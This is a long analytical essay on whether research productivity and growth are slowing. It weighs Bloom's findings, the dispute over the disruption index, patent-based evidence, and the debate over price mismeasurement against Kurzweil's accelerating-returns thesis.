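Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, but chips also improved much faster. Research productivity fell by only about 0.2% for each 1% gain in chip density, compared with more than 3% for each 1% gain in total factor productivity in the whole economy. Bloom's team concludes that chips had the mildest diminishing returns of the cases they could compare. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies expanded their research so quickly, probably in response to demand from many industries for better chips.

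These numbers give values for r in Ord's equation, which sets how strongly progress depends on the level already reached. With a constant number of researchers, r is 1 minus the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1% of progress. r is therefore 0.8 for chips and less than −2 for the whole economy. Kurzweil's basic model requires an r of 1, so his assumption is nearly right for chips but badly wrong for the whole economy.

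### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones, who is not the Jones on Bloom's team, has proposed a reason why research might get harder even if plenty of good ideas are left. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (Jones, 2009), he argues that because nobody is born knowing anything, each generation has more to learn as knowledge accumulates before it can add something new.

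Researchers can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by learning a narrower field, which means that an invention drawing on several fields needs several people. If four specialists now produce an invention that one person could once have made, output per researcher has fallen by three-quarters, even though each specialist is as clever as that person was.

Jones tested this using data on many inventors. Over time, the average age at first patent rose, teams grew larger and inventors specialized more. Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge also specialized more and worked in larger teams, but their age at first invention varied little between fields. The simplest version of the theory doesn't explain this, because it predicts that people in these fields will train longer. They may instead cope with the extra knowledge by specializing.

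*Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2010) studied Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors. Later generations were less productive when young and did not make up for it after early middle age, so they had fewer productive years. The decline in early productivity closely followed changes in the age at which they got their doctorates. The loss is especially serious if people have their best ideas when young.

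A later start can explain only a small part of the 41-fold fall that Bloom's team found. Someone who begins research at 30 instead of 23 and retires at 65 loses only a sixth of their research career. Specialization would have to account for much more of it. Larger teams don't prove that there is a burden, since cheap travel and email also make it easier to work together. Still, the theory explains why a field can slow down without running out of discoveries. It also suggests that better ways to teach or search existing knowledge could raise research productivity.

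### Percentages and amounts

Equitable Growth published the objection that percentage growth is an arbitrary benchmark, and the choice of benchmark makes an enormous difference for chips. Chip density rose by a factor of about three million between 1971 and 2014, so the number of transistors added to a chip each year rose about as much. Research effort rose by a factor of 18. Measured in transistors added per year, each effective researcher therefore achieved about 165,000 times as much in 2014 as in 1971.

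Measuring gains in absolute rather than percentage terms makes much less difference in other fields, such as agriculture. Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so a 1% gain added only about twice as many bushels in 2015 as in 1960. Research on corn seed rose 23-fold, so bushels gained per researcher still fell by more than a factor of 10.

Research productivity has also fallen across the whole economy, even when growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is measured in absolute amounts instead of percentages. TFP grew by about 1.5% a year between the 1930s and the early 2000s, so it roughly tripled. As a result, the gain per researcher fell by a factor of about 14 in absolute terms, compared with 41 in percentage terms. The economist Thomas Philippon has argued that TFP tends to grow by constant amounts instead of constant percentages. Even if he is right, producing each of those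 amounts now takes many more researchers.

The medical figures don't depend on this choice. American life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, not by a steady percentage, so Bloom's team counted drugs and years of life in absolute numbers from the start.

### New products and poor measures of effort

A study of corn or computer chips cannot detect progress that comes from entirely new products. Researchers might find steam engines harder and harder to improve, then move on to electric motors and later to semiconductors. Research productivity could fall within every product line while staying constant overall.

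Bloom's team answers with figures for the whole economy, which include the gains from new products as far as TFP captures them and also show a steep fall in research productivity. But economists in the late 1990s had raised the opposite possibility, that national figures might mislead because a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products. Research effort could then rise nationally while staying constant for each product. The case studies are evidence against this, because effort rose many times over for individual crops and for chips.

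Research into new kinds of products could still be as productive as ever if the number of people doing it has stayed constant and all the extra researchers have worked on improving existing products. The team thinks this is unlikely, because it is hard to see why a growing country with productive inventors would never employ more of them.

The measure of research effort is more open to criticism. For the whole economy, it includes spending on software, books, music and films as well as research and development. A studio that doubles its film budget adds to measured research effort, but wouldn't normally be expected to make factories more productive. Almost all of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from this measure, so the size of the fall is uncertain, even if research productivity clearly fell.

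Researchers may also duplicate one another's work. In that case, doubling their number produces less than twice as many ideas, even if ideas are no harder to find. Bloom's team repeated the calculations assuming that output rises with effort to the power of 0.75, so that twice the effort produces 68% more output. Research productivity then halves every 17 years instead of every 13 in the whole economy, and every 14 years instead of every 10 in chips.

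Research productivity may have fallen for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. Bloom and his coauthors mention that established companies may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, and that a decline in basic research may have made other research less productive. Ekerdt and Wu argue in a 2024 paper that average researcher productivity falls when more workers move into research, because people differ in their talent for it. They expect this effect to be temporary. Dividing spending by wages partly corrects for it, to the extent that pay reflects talent.

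### Have ideas or growth become harder to find?

Bloom's team infers the number of new ideas from growth. If researchers kept producing good ideas but those ideas failed to raise output, the method would still record a fall in research productivity. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of a better seed that farmers never plant, perhaps because they haven't heard of it or think it too risky. Yields would stay flat even though the plant breeders had succeeded.

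Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore examined the two steps separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first released in 2025. They asked whether research still produces ideas, measured by patents, and whether ideas still produce growth. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of private American employers from 1977 to 2021. These records show the same general pattern that Bloom's team found. Research spending rose threefold after inflation, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat.

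They then tested four things that people might mean by saying that ideas have become harder to find.

Companies listed on the stock market have been getting fewer patents for each dollar of research, but across all companies the number rose between 1977 and 2017. Asterisk reports a 50% increase at the average firm, but notes that the data are too variable to be sure there was any increase. It also reports that "breakthrough" patents per research dollar tripled. These are patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them.

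Fort's team also looked at how a company's patenting changed when it spent more on research. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in research spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents. By the mid-2010s, it was associated with about 4.8% more. The researchers do not claim that the spending caused the patents, but it is hard to see why the figure would nearly double if ideas were becoming scarcer.

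They also checked whether patenting had declined across all companies for reasons unrelated to the companies' own research. They found a statistically significant long-term decline in only 2 of 18 versions of the analysis.

Finally, they tested whether patents were still associated with growth. Sales per worker grew faster at companies whose stock of patents grew faster, and this link was strongest in the latest years. But the growth that all companies shared after accounting for their patents had weakened, and it was especially low after 2002.

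This seriously challenges Bloom's explanation, and it uses much broader data than his team's sample of listed companies. Listed companies' share of patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12%, while the share held by companies in information, management and professional services rose to 66%. That shift resembles Thiel's contrast between bits and atoms, so the overall rise in breakthroughs may hide a slowdown in physical technology.

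The main weakness is that patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Fort's team acknowledges that unpatented ideas might matter more for growth and might be getting scarcer. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity and notes that they do not rise and fall together. For example, publications per researcher have risen sharply, but breakthroughs have not kept pace.

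Patents could have become less meaningful without weakening their link with growth, though Fort's team argues otherwise. Suppose a company whose patents grow by an extra 10% tends to gain an extra 1% in productivity, and then every company starts filing 20% more patents on the same inventions. Companies with faster patent growth would still outperform the others by the same margin, but the additional patents would predict a 2% gain in productivity that doesn't occur. The analysis would show a steady link and a fall in the growth shared by all companies, which is the pattern Fort's team found. The rise in breakthrough patents makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

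According to Asterisk, the team also found in the 2025 version that the average patent's value to stock market investors had fallen. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward good inventions less than they used to, but investors may simply be right that the average new patent is worth less.

If ideas are still plentiful, something else must be holding back growth. Asterisk attributes this to weaker competition. It cites research by Decker and colleagues, who found that individual companies' productivity had grown as fast as before, but that more productive companies were taking less business from less productive ones than they used to. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the think tank where Goldschlag works, adds regulation, slower labor force growth, and the slower spread of ideas from leading companies to the rest. Fort's data do not show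 which of these is responsible.

The slow spread of ideas makes the two explanations hard to separate. Fort's team suggests that companies may now gain less from other companies' inventions. That could be because leading companies guard their knowledge better, or because new inventions are narrower and less useful to others. In the second case, the kind of ideas that raise growth across the economy would have become harder to find after all.

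Slow adoption also explains some of Bloom's cases much better than others. It could well hold back crop yields, company sales and national productivity. It cannot explain the chip figures, because engineers count the transistors on manufactured chips regardless of how many people buy them. It also cannot easily explain why drug companies needed so much more research for each approved drug, though stricter testing rules might.

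## Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Breakthrough patents, as identified by their wording, have become more common relative to research spending, but new work looks less and less like a break with the past when judged by citations. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, *Nature*, 2023) reported that both scientific papers and patents had become far less likely to make earlier work obsolete. It became one of the best-known pieces of evidence for a slowdown, and critics have argued for three years that much of the decline comes from errors in the data.

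### The disruption index

When James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953, they replaced an earlier model by Linus Pauling. Biologists who cited the new paper had little reason to cite Pauling's model. When a paper extends an existing theory instead, later authors tend to cite the paper and the theory together. The disruption index, or CD index, measures this difference.

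Suppose a paper cites two older ones. Over the next five years, ten other papers cite the new paper, the older ones, or both. Six cite only the new paper, and each counts as +1. Two cite it along with one of the older papers, and each counts as −1. The other two cite an older paper and ignore the new one, so they count as 0. The new paper's score is the average, (6 − 2) / 10, or 0.4. In general,

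CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, B the number that cite both it and its references, and R the number that cite only its references. Scores run from −1, for work that purely consolidates what came before, to 1, for work that completely displaces it.

Watson and Crick's paper scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used established theorems to calculate how electrons behave, scores −0.22. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on viruses with RNA genomes scores −0.55. All three papers reported work that won a Nobel Prize, so a low score doesn't mean a discovery was unimportant.

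### The reported fall

Park and colleagues calculated the index for 25 million papers published between 1945 and 2010 and for 3.9 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2010. Average scores fell in all four scientific fields and all five technology fields they examined. The table gives the fields with the smallest and largest percentage falls.

| Field | Average at start | Average in 2010 | Fall |
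|---|---|---|---|
| Papers: social sciences (from 1945) | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
| Papers: physical sciences (from 1945) | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents: computers and communications (from 1980) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents: drugs and medical (from 1980) | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Scores fell fastest in the early years, and patent scores began to level off between 2000 and 2005. The team found a similar decline in four other databases of papers, in leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and among Nobel-winning papers.

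The verbs used in titles also changed, from ones such as "produce" and "determine" to ones such as "improve" and "enhance". The number of different words in titles fell relative to the total, though some of that fall may simply reflect the growing number of titles, because common words are repeated more often as titles are added.

Citation habits also changed over these decades, so the team had to check that the index was not just reflecting those changes. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021), an earlier version of the article, describes three checks. The team adjusted the index for the growing number of references. They ran a regression, a statistical model that estimated the trend while controlling for factors such as the number of works each paper cited. They also shuffled the citations at random, without changing how many each paper made and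 received, and found that papers scored lower with their real citations than with the shuffled ones, by a margin that grew over time.

The researchers thought the similar decline across fields was evidence against the idea that the easy discoveries had run out, since different fields would probably run out of them at different times. But a shared fault in the data would also produce a similar decline in every field.

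### Records with no references

A paper with no references scores 1 if anyone cites it, because it has no references for later papers to cite. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents scoring exactly 1 from the original article's histograms. These works still counted toward the averages.

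Even a small group of these records can create a trend. Suppose ordinary papers average 0.02 in both an early year and a later one, but 30% of records lack references in the early year and only 2% do in the later one. The overall average falls from 0.31 to 0.04 even though scientists are doing the same kind of work.

Holst and colleagues argue that something like this happened. When they removed the works scoring 1 from the original data, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also opened the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that their databases listed as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. On this account, the graph declines mostly because database companies got better at recording references.

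The original checks could not detect the problem. The regression assumed that the score changes gradually with the number of references, but it can change abruptly between zero references and one. The shuffling preserved the number of references in each record, so records with none still scored 1, and the shuffled data showed almost the same decline as the real data.

### Longer reference lists and missing patents

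Other critics object to the index even when the records are complete. In *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023) point out that authors now cite many more works, which pushes scores toward zero.

The paper in the earlier example scored 0.4 when it cited two older works. Suppose it had also cited ten popular background papers. Of the six later papers that cited the new paper but neither of those works, three might also cite one of the background papers, and another 90 papers might cite the background papers without citing the new one. F would then be 3, B would be 5 and R would be 92, so the score would drop to −0.02 even though the discovery is the same.

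In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025), the three researchers reanalyzed the trend. They claimed that disruptiveness might even have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. In *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the original article, reply that this analysis starts in 1995, after the steepest part of the decline. They add that it leaves out papers with fewer than ten references, which could remove some of the most disruptive work.

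Patents have an additional problem because the data begin in 1976. If an inventor in 1980 cited only patents from the 1960s, the database has no record of those citations and the invention looks more original than it was. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) urged policymakers to be cautious about the original result for such reasons. Macher and colleagues later added the missing references, along with patent applications. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the decline remained but was more modest, and the number of highly disruptive patents rebounded after 2008, especially in information technology. However, *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) shows mathematically that missing citations can bias the index in either direction.

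### How much of the decline survives

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answered Holst's team partly by criticizing its data. Web of Science, the main database behind the original article, is not freely available, so Holst's team had relied heavily on SciSciNet, an open alternative. About a fifth of the SciSciNet records that Park's team could check were not research. They included millions of editorials, letters and obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 Dr. Seuss books. Such works rarely cite anything, and their share of the records fell from 40% to 8% between 1945 and 2010.

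Park and colleagues also looked up the 100 papers that the critics had checked by hand. Web of Science contained 48 of them and had correctly recorded references for 45. The original study had excluded the other three. These findings seriously weaken the hand check as evidence about the original data on papers, but they don't explain why the decline in those data nearly vanished when the critics removed the works scoring 1. Some of those works may be breakthroughs, since Dennis Gabor's paper introducing holography had no references, but nobody has shown that most of them are.

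Park's team then applied the critics' regression, which treats works without references separately, to the original data. The average score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. The team says the drop for papers is comparable to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

These figures are consistent with both sides being partly right. Before adjustment, scores for papers fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so only about a fifth of the decline remains after adjustment. Patent scores fell by 0.24 in computing and 0.35 in drugs before adjustment, and roughly half of that decline remains. The regression also adjusts for other changes, such as longer reference lists, so records without references do not account for the whole difference between the adjusted and unadjusted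 declines.

The remaining decline in papers looks small on a scale from −1 to 1 but large in a ranking, because most scores are close together. A rise of 0.082 would lift a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile. The Nobel comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because it also means the index barely separates Nobel-winning papers from ordinary ones.

One of the new tests in the reply is weak. Park's team used a version of the index without R and found that real scores declined while scores in shuffled data stayed flat. But in shuffled data, later papers almost never cite both a paper and its references, so nearly every paper scores close to 1 in every year. The shuffled scores would therefore stay flat even if missing references had caused the entire decline in the real data.

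### The dispute in 2026

*Nature* published the critique and the reply together on August 12, 2026, about three years after Holst's team submitted its work. The critique's title was now softer, referring to errors that "can partially drive" the decline. VUB (2026), the critics' university, still said in its announcement that almost all of the decline disappears after correction, but added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the reply had refuted the criticism.

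Curry and Waltman (2026), who belong to neither team, wrote in *Disruption eruption* that the exchange had not settled the debate. They blamed closed data and slow publication for making it so hard to resolve. Holst's team says it reconstructed the Web of Science analysis and that its criticism holds. Funk says the team did the reconstruction improperly. By October, Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, saw signs of a possible compromise.

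Park and his coauthors also point to how many other studies agree with them. The 2026 inventory by Wu and colleagues covers 105, most of which report a decline. The count overstates the independent support, because many of the studies apply similar indexes to the same databases. The inventory even includes Holst's critique, on the grounds that its regression found a statistically significant decline.

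Studies that don't use citations are more useful. One analysis of the text of American patents found that by 2010 their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. But another text-based measure rose and fell with the economy instead of declining steadily. The inventory lists exceptions, such as fetal surgery, where disruptiveness rose, and AI research, where it rose after 2014. These exceptions are evidence that the index does not automatically fall in every field.

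The evidence supports a modest decline in average disruptiveness better than it supports the collapse of around 90% that the 2023 article reported.

### Asking scientists about Nobel Prizes

Citations are an indirect way to judge discoveries. In 2018, Patrick Collison, cofounder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists directly which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field was more important. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, gives the example of a physicist choosing between the Compton effect, which won in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. Collison and Nielsen used the answers to estimate how often scientists would rate a discovery from one decade as more important than a discovery from another.

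*Science is getting harder* reports that physicists preferred discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics emerged, and rated later decades lower. The results look better for chemistry and medicine, where scientists preferred discoveries from the second half of the century to those from the first, with no clear trend after 1950. Since the number of scientists grew enormously, research productivity could have fallen even if the quality of discoveries held steady.

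The survey has the advantage of comparing the importance of discoveries, which the disruption index does not measure. However, scientists may favor old discoveries because they learned them from textbooks and know what followed from them. The survey also covers only the few discoveries that win prizes, so it would miss a large increase in very good work just below that level.

Collison and Nielsen's survey of Nobel-winning discoveries stops at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by 2018, according to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). They found this shortage suggestive in itself. Before the 1970s, about 90% of prizes went to work from the previous 20 years, according to Clancy, but by 2015 the share had fallen to around half.

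The wait between a discovery and its prize may be growing because newer discoveries are less impressive or, as UnHerd notes, because committees are taking longer to see which ones matter. A growing backlog would also explain the delay. If scientists make more prizeworthy discoveries each year but the number of prizes stays the same, the wait gets longer even though science is doing well.

### What a real fall would mean

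A field can advance quickly without displacing its earlier work. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law for decades by repeatedly improving the integrated circuit. Improving a chip and citing the earlier designs counts as consolidating by this measure, however much faster the new chip runs. The patent for Google's original method of ranking web pages scores only 0.16.

A high score can also be misleading. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), a summary of research by Jens Newig and thirteen coauthors, reports that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabeled ideas, missing citations, or groups of researchers who ignore one another. If researchers became better at acknowledging earlier work, disruptiveness scores would fall and science would be healthier.

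The average also depends on how much ordinary work gets published. In the original data, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total grew rapidly. If there are 100 breakthroughs every year while annual output grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000, the share of breakthroughs falls from 10% to 1%. The number of highly disruptive works is also uncertain, because every cited work without recorded references is placed in the most disruptive group.

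If the count is roughly right, it fits a steady pace of major advances better than a collapse. It also fits poorly with Kurzweil's estimate that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, since far more researchers with far better tools would be producing about as many major advances as before. The count is an even weaker guide to living standards. The science writer Philip Ball notes that evidence for the Big Bang and the discovery of the Higgs boson transformed physics without affecting economic growth.

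A real decline would matter most if scientists were neglecting promising new directions. Park's team found that researchers increasingly cite older work, their own work and a narrower range of work, and that all three habits are associated with lower disruption scores. Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence that AI use is further narrowing the range of topics researchers study. A field that stays with familiar ideas can keep improving for decades, but it may take longer to find new ones when those ideas reach their limits.

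## Whether the statistics miss recent progress

Bloom's team could count transistors and drug approvals directly, but the growth figures used by Gordon, Cowen and Vollrath depend on official estimates of real output. If those estimates now miss more of the benefits of new technology than they used to, part of the measured slowdown is not real.

Kurzweil argued in 2001 that productivity figures greatly understate progress because they leave out most improvements in quality. His examples included safer cars, more effective drugs, and ordering groceries online in five minutes. He cited an estimate by the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils that better quality had raised the value of existing goods by 1.5% a year for 20 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, he wrote, allowed for only 0.5%. If so, official inflation was at least a percentage point too high and real growth a point too low, even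 before counting entirely new products.

After growth slowed in the mid-2000s, other writers suggested that the statistics were missing gains from smartphones, social networks and free online services, which people spend hours using but pay little for. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calls this the mismeasurement hypothesis and names Brynjolfsson, Mokyr and the economist Martin Feldstein among those who have proposed versions of it.

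### How a price index loses quality

Statisticians can't add up quantities of different things, such as haircuts and laptops, so they measure real output by dividing spending by a price index. If spending on televisions rises by 4% and the index rises by 1%, real output has grown by about 3%. If the index overstates inflation by one percentage point, measured growth is too low by about one point.

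Growth statistics can miss improvements in products. Suppose a new $10 lamp replaces an old $10 lamp and is twice as bright. Buyers get twice as much light for their money, so the price of light has halved. An index that follows the price of a lamp shows no change, so the growth figures leave out the improvement.

In the 1990s, Nordhaus measured the price of light per unit of brightness, from candles through oil and gas lamps to electric bulbs, and found that conventional methods overstated it by a factor of roughly 1,000 over two centuries, or about 3.6% a year. Price indexes are especially likely to miss gains from a change of technology. An index that follows the price of gas until people switch to electricity, and the price of electricity afterward, doesn't record that the switch made light cheaper. Few products have improved as much as lighting, so his figure can't be applied to the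 whole economy.

Statisticians do try to correct for quality. For computers, they use the prices of many models to estimate what each feature is worth, then remove the value of added features from the price change. Kurzweil complained that the statistics treated a $1,000 computer as no better than one from ten years earlier, but this was a poor example. Official computer prices fell by about 19% a year between 1995 and 2004, according to Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*

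The corrections can fail, though. After 2010, the official index for business PCs fell no faster than the average price buyers paid, which implied that PCs had stopped improving. Statisticians can also add new products too late. VCRs and cell phones entered the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already dropped by around 80%.

### Why the error has to grow

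American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. If the statistics understated growth by one percentage point every year, the true figures would be 3.8% and 2.3%, and the slowdown would still be 1.5 points. For mismeasurement to explain the whole slowdown, the understatement must have grown by 1.5 points between the two periods. Kurzweil's evidence was about the size of the error and came from before the slowdown.

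Gordon raised a related objection in a comment published with the paper by Byrne and colleagues. He argued that for mismeasurement to explain the slowdowns, errors of about 1.5 points would have had to appear after 1973, vanish around 1995 and return after 2004, although statisticians' methods had hardly changed. This is a good reason to doubt the explanation, but the same methods could miss more progress in years when products change faster, so the errors have to be estimated.

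### Errors in the price of technology

Byrne and colleagues rebuilt the price indexes for computers and communications equipment using consistent research for the periods before and after 2004. They then made rougher corrections for other likely errors. The table shows how much each correction changes annual growth in output per hour in American business.

| Percentage points a year | 1995–2004 | 2004–2014 |
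|---|---|---|
| Official growth | 3.26 | 1.44 |
| Computers and communications equipment | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Software and specialized equipment | +0.11 | +0.06 |
| Training, branding and other intangible investment | +0.11 | −0.01 |
| Internet access and online shopping | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Switching to cheaper foreign suppliers | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Fracking | 0 | +0.05 |
| Corrected growth | 3.68 | 1.73 |

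The corrections raise growth in both periods, but more in the faster-growing one, so the slowdown increases slightly, from 1.82 to 1.95 percentage points.

Computers explain much of this odd result. The error in their official prices grew from about 8 points a year to 12, but American production of computers and communications equipment shrank from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. A 10-point error in the price of these goods would therefore have hidden 0.29 points of growth in the late 1990s but only 0.05 in 2014. Errors in the price of imported computers don't affect GDP, because they distort investment and imports by equal amounts, which cancel out.

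The corrections explain a little more of the slowdown in total factor productivity (TFP). Better machines count as an input as well as an output, so the corrections for equipment nearly cancel. The other corrections reduce the TFP slowdown by about a tenth, from 1.33 percentage points to about 1.2.

The software figures are the least certain, because researchers have little direct evidence on the prices of custom programs. The team therefore tried an extreme case in which software prices fell 5 percentage points a year faster than in the official figures, but only after 2004. This added only 0.1 percentage points to growth in output per hour. Growth also slowed sharply in manufacturing and in wholesale and retail trade, where statisticians measure output relatively well.

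Syverson calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, American output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or about $8,400 per person. Digital industries, defined broadly enough to include telephone companies and film studios, made up only 7.7% of the economy in 2004. Their real output grew by 64% over the next 11 years, but it would have had to grow almost fivefold to account for all the missing output.

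He also compared 30 countries. Productivity growth slowed in all of them except Spain, and the average fall was 1.2 percentage points a year. The slowdown was no larger in countries where more homes had broadband or where digital industries were bigger. This comparison is better at ruling out a large effect than a small one, because its margin of error allows for a slowdown about a third of a percentage point deeper where broadband use was 20 percentage points higher.

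The statistics could also contain large errors outside the digital industries. The economist Martin Baily said that Byrne and colleagues had changed his mind about the slowdown, but he warned that official figures still miss improvements in hospital care. This is a serious gap in the measurement of growth, but it would help to explain the slowdown only if hospitals had improved faster since 2004 than before, or if health care's growing share of the economy had made the error matter much more.

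### When a rival's product replaces an old one

In *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018) studied an error that could affect any industry. When a competitor's better product drives an older one off the market, statisticians often can't compare the two directly, so they assume the older product's price changed in line with those of surviving products. But buyers gain most when a better product replaces an older one.

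In the team's example, 80% of products don't improve, and their prices rise by 4%. Existing makers improve another 10%, so those prices fall by 6% after adjusting for quality. Rivals replace the last 10% with better products, and quality-adjusted prices there also fall by 6%. True inflation is 2%, but statisticians who leave out the last group get 2.9%. If total spending rises by 4%, real growth is 2%, but the official figure is 1.1%.

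The researchers used census records on American workplaces to estimate the size of the error. If new shops and factories offer better value than official prices suggest, customers will move to them and the older ones will lose market share. The researchers measured that loss by share of employment, then used estimates of how readily customers switch between competitors to convert it into growth missing from the statistics.

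| Annual growth (%) | Official | Missing | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–1995 | 1.80 | 0.52 | 2.32 |
| 1996–2005 | 2.68 | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| 2006–2013 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.63 |

(The official column is TFP growth including the contribution of research, on a scale that makes it larger than the usual TFP figures.)

Over the 30 years, the statistics missed more than a fifth of true growth, which supports Kurzweil's complaint that they understate it. But official growth fell by 1.70 percentage points after 2005 while missing growth rose by only 0.17, so the increase in missing growth explains a tenth of the slowdown. More than 60% of the missing growth came from hotels, restaurants and shops, perhaps because national chains were opening new branches, and almost none came from manufacturing.

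The estimate that missing growth explains a tenth of the slowdown depends on the method. The main calculation counts a workplace as new competition only once it is five years old. If new workplaces count immediately, missing growth falls after 2005 and explains none of the slowdown. If market share is measured by payroll instead of employment, missing growth rises by 0.42 points and explains a quarter. The method also assumes that new products come from new workplaces, so it would miss a better product that a software company launches from its existing office.

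### Free services

GDP counts what people pay for something, not what it is worth to them. Economists call the difference consumer surplus, and for a free service it is the entire value to the user.

Advertising pays for most free services, and the national accounts treat it as a cost of selling other products. Statisticians could instead count the services as household consumption, valued at what they cost to provide. Byrne and colleagues found that this would make almost no difference to growth. All advertising, including television and print, comes to about 1.3% of business output, and much of the advertising on Google and Facebook replaced advertising in older media.

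Consumer surplus could be much larger. Syverson updated five published estimates of what internet access was worth to Americans. Four came to $132 billion or less in 2015, under 5% of the missing $2.7 trillion of output. The fifth used a method by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Pete Klenow, who inferred the value of internet access from the time people spend online. Syverson valued every hour of leisure at the average after-tax wage, $21.90, and got a gain of $842 billion since 2004, just under a third of the missing output.

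Even this estimate may be too high. It assumes that only 12% of Americans had broadband in 2004, but Gordon's figure is 29% of households. Using his figure lowers the gain to about $650 billion, or a quarter of the missing output.

Syverson also looked for signs that companies were paying people to make products and then giving those products away. If they were, total income in the economy should exceed total spending on its output. Income was higher by an average of 0.4% of GDP from 2005 to 2014. But the gap had opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and the extra income went to profits rather than wages.

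Byrne and colleagues argue that most of the surplus doesn't belong in productivity figures anyway. A parent who buys a soccer ball and spends an afternoon playing with the children gets far more from it than the price of the ball, but businesses haven't become more productive. They treat time spent on YouTube the same way. This is right for measuring how much firms produce per hour, but free services should count if the question is whether life is improving more slowly, as it is for Cowen.

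But if recent free services count, earlier ones should too. E-mail, search engines and Wikipedia all arrived before 2004, and free television reached almost every American home in the early 1950s.

Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis have tried to measure surplus more directly by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service. In a 2019 study with Felix Eggers, the median Facebook user in 2016 wanted about $48 to give up the site for a month, and the researchers enforced the deal for some participants. The median American wanted roughly $17,500 to go without search engines for a year.

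That is twice the $8,400 of missing output per person, but it measures the total value of search engines, much of which people already enjoyed in 2004. The growth in surplus since then is much smaller. In later work with other economists, Brynjolfsson and Collis estimated that including Facebook would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth since 2004.

In 2025, the two economists estimated that 82 million American users valued generative AI at an average of $98 a month. That comes to about $97 billion for 2024, or around 0.3% of GDP. Since few people used these tools before late 2022, nearly all of this value is new, and counting it would have added about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth over two years. These gains came far too late to explain a slowdown that began in 2004, but similar ones could make official figures a worse measure of AI's benefits.

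In the main estimates, mismeasurement could explain between none and about a tenth of the slowdown in business productivity after 2004, and in the most favorable variant it could explain a quarter. For well-being more broadly, free services might make up for between a sixth and a third of the slowdown. Most of the slowdown is therefore real. Kurzweil is right that official figures understate growth, but for returns to be accelerating, the understatement would have to grow fast enough to turn a falling growth rate into a rising one.

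### Prices before 1947 and the 1970s slowdown

Mismeasurement is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the slowdown of the 1970s than for the one after 2004. The earlier slowdown, as the economist Zvi Griliches pointed out in 1994, was concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure, while the later one was not.

It also depends on a comparison with earlier decades, including the "black hole" in the price data from 1914 to 1947. In 1999, Gordon reported hints that the indexes' earlier errors differed from later ones. Official indexes for durable equipment seemed to overstate inflation less before 1947 than afterward. For housing and clothing, they may even have understated price increases between 1930 and 1970, which would make growth in those years look too fast. If the indexes overstated inflation in the 1990s, growth then would look too slow. Both errors would exaggerate the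 "big wave" in Gordon's productivity table, and he conceded that they might explain some of it.

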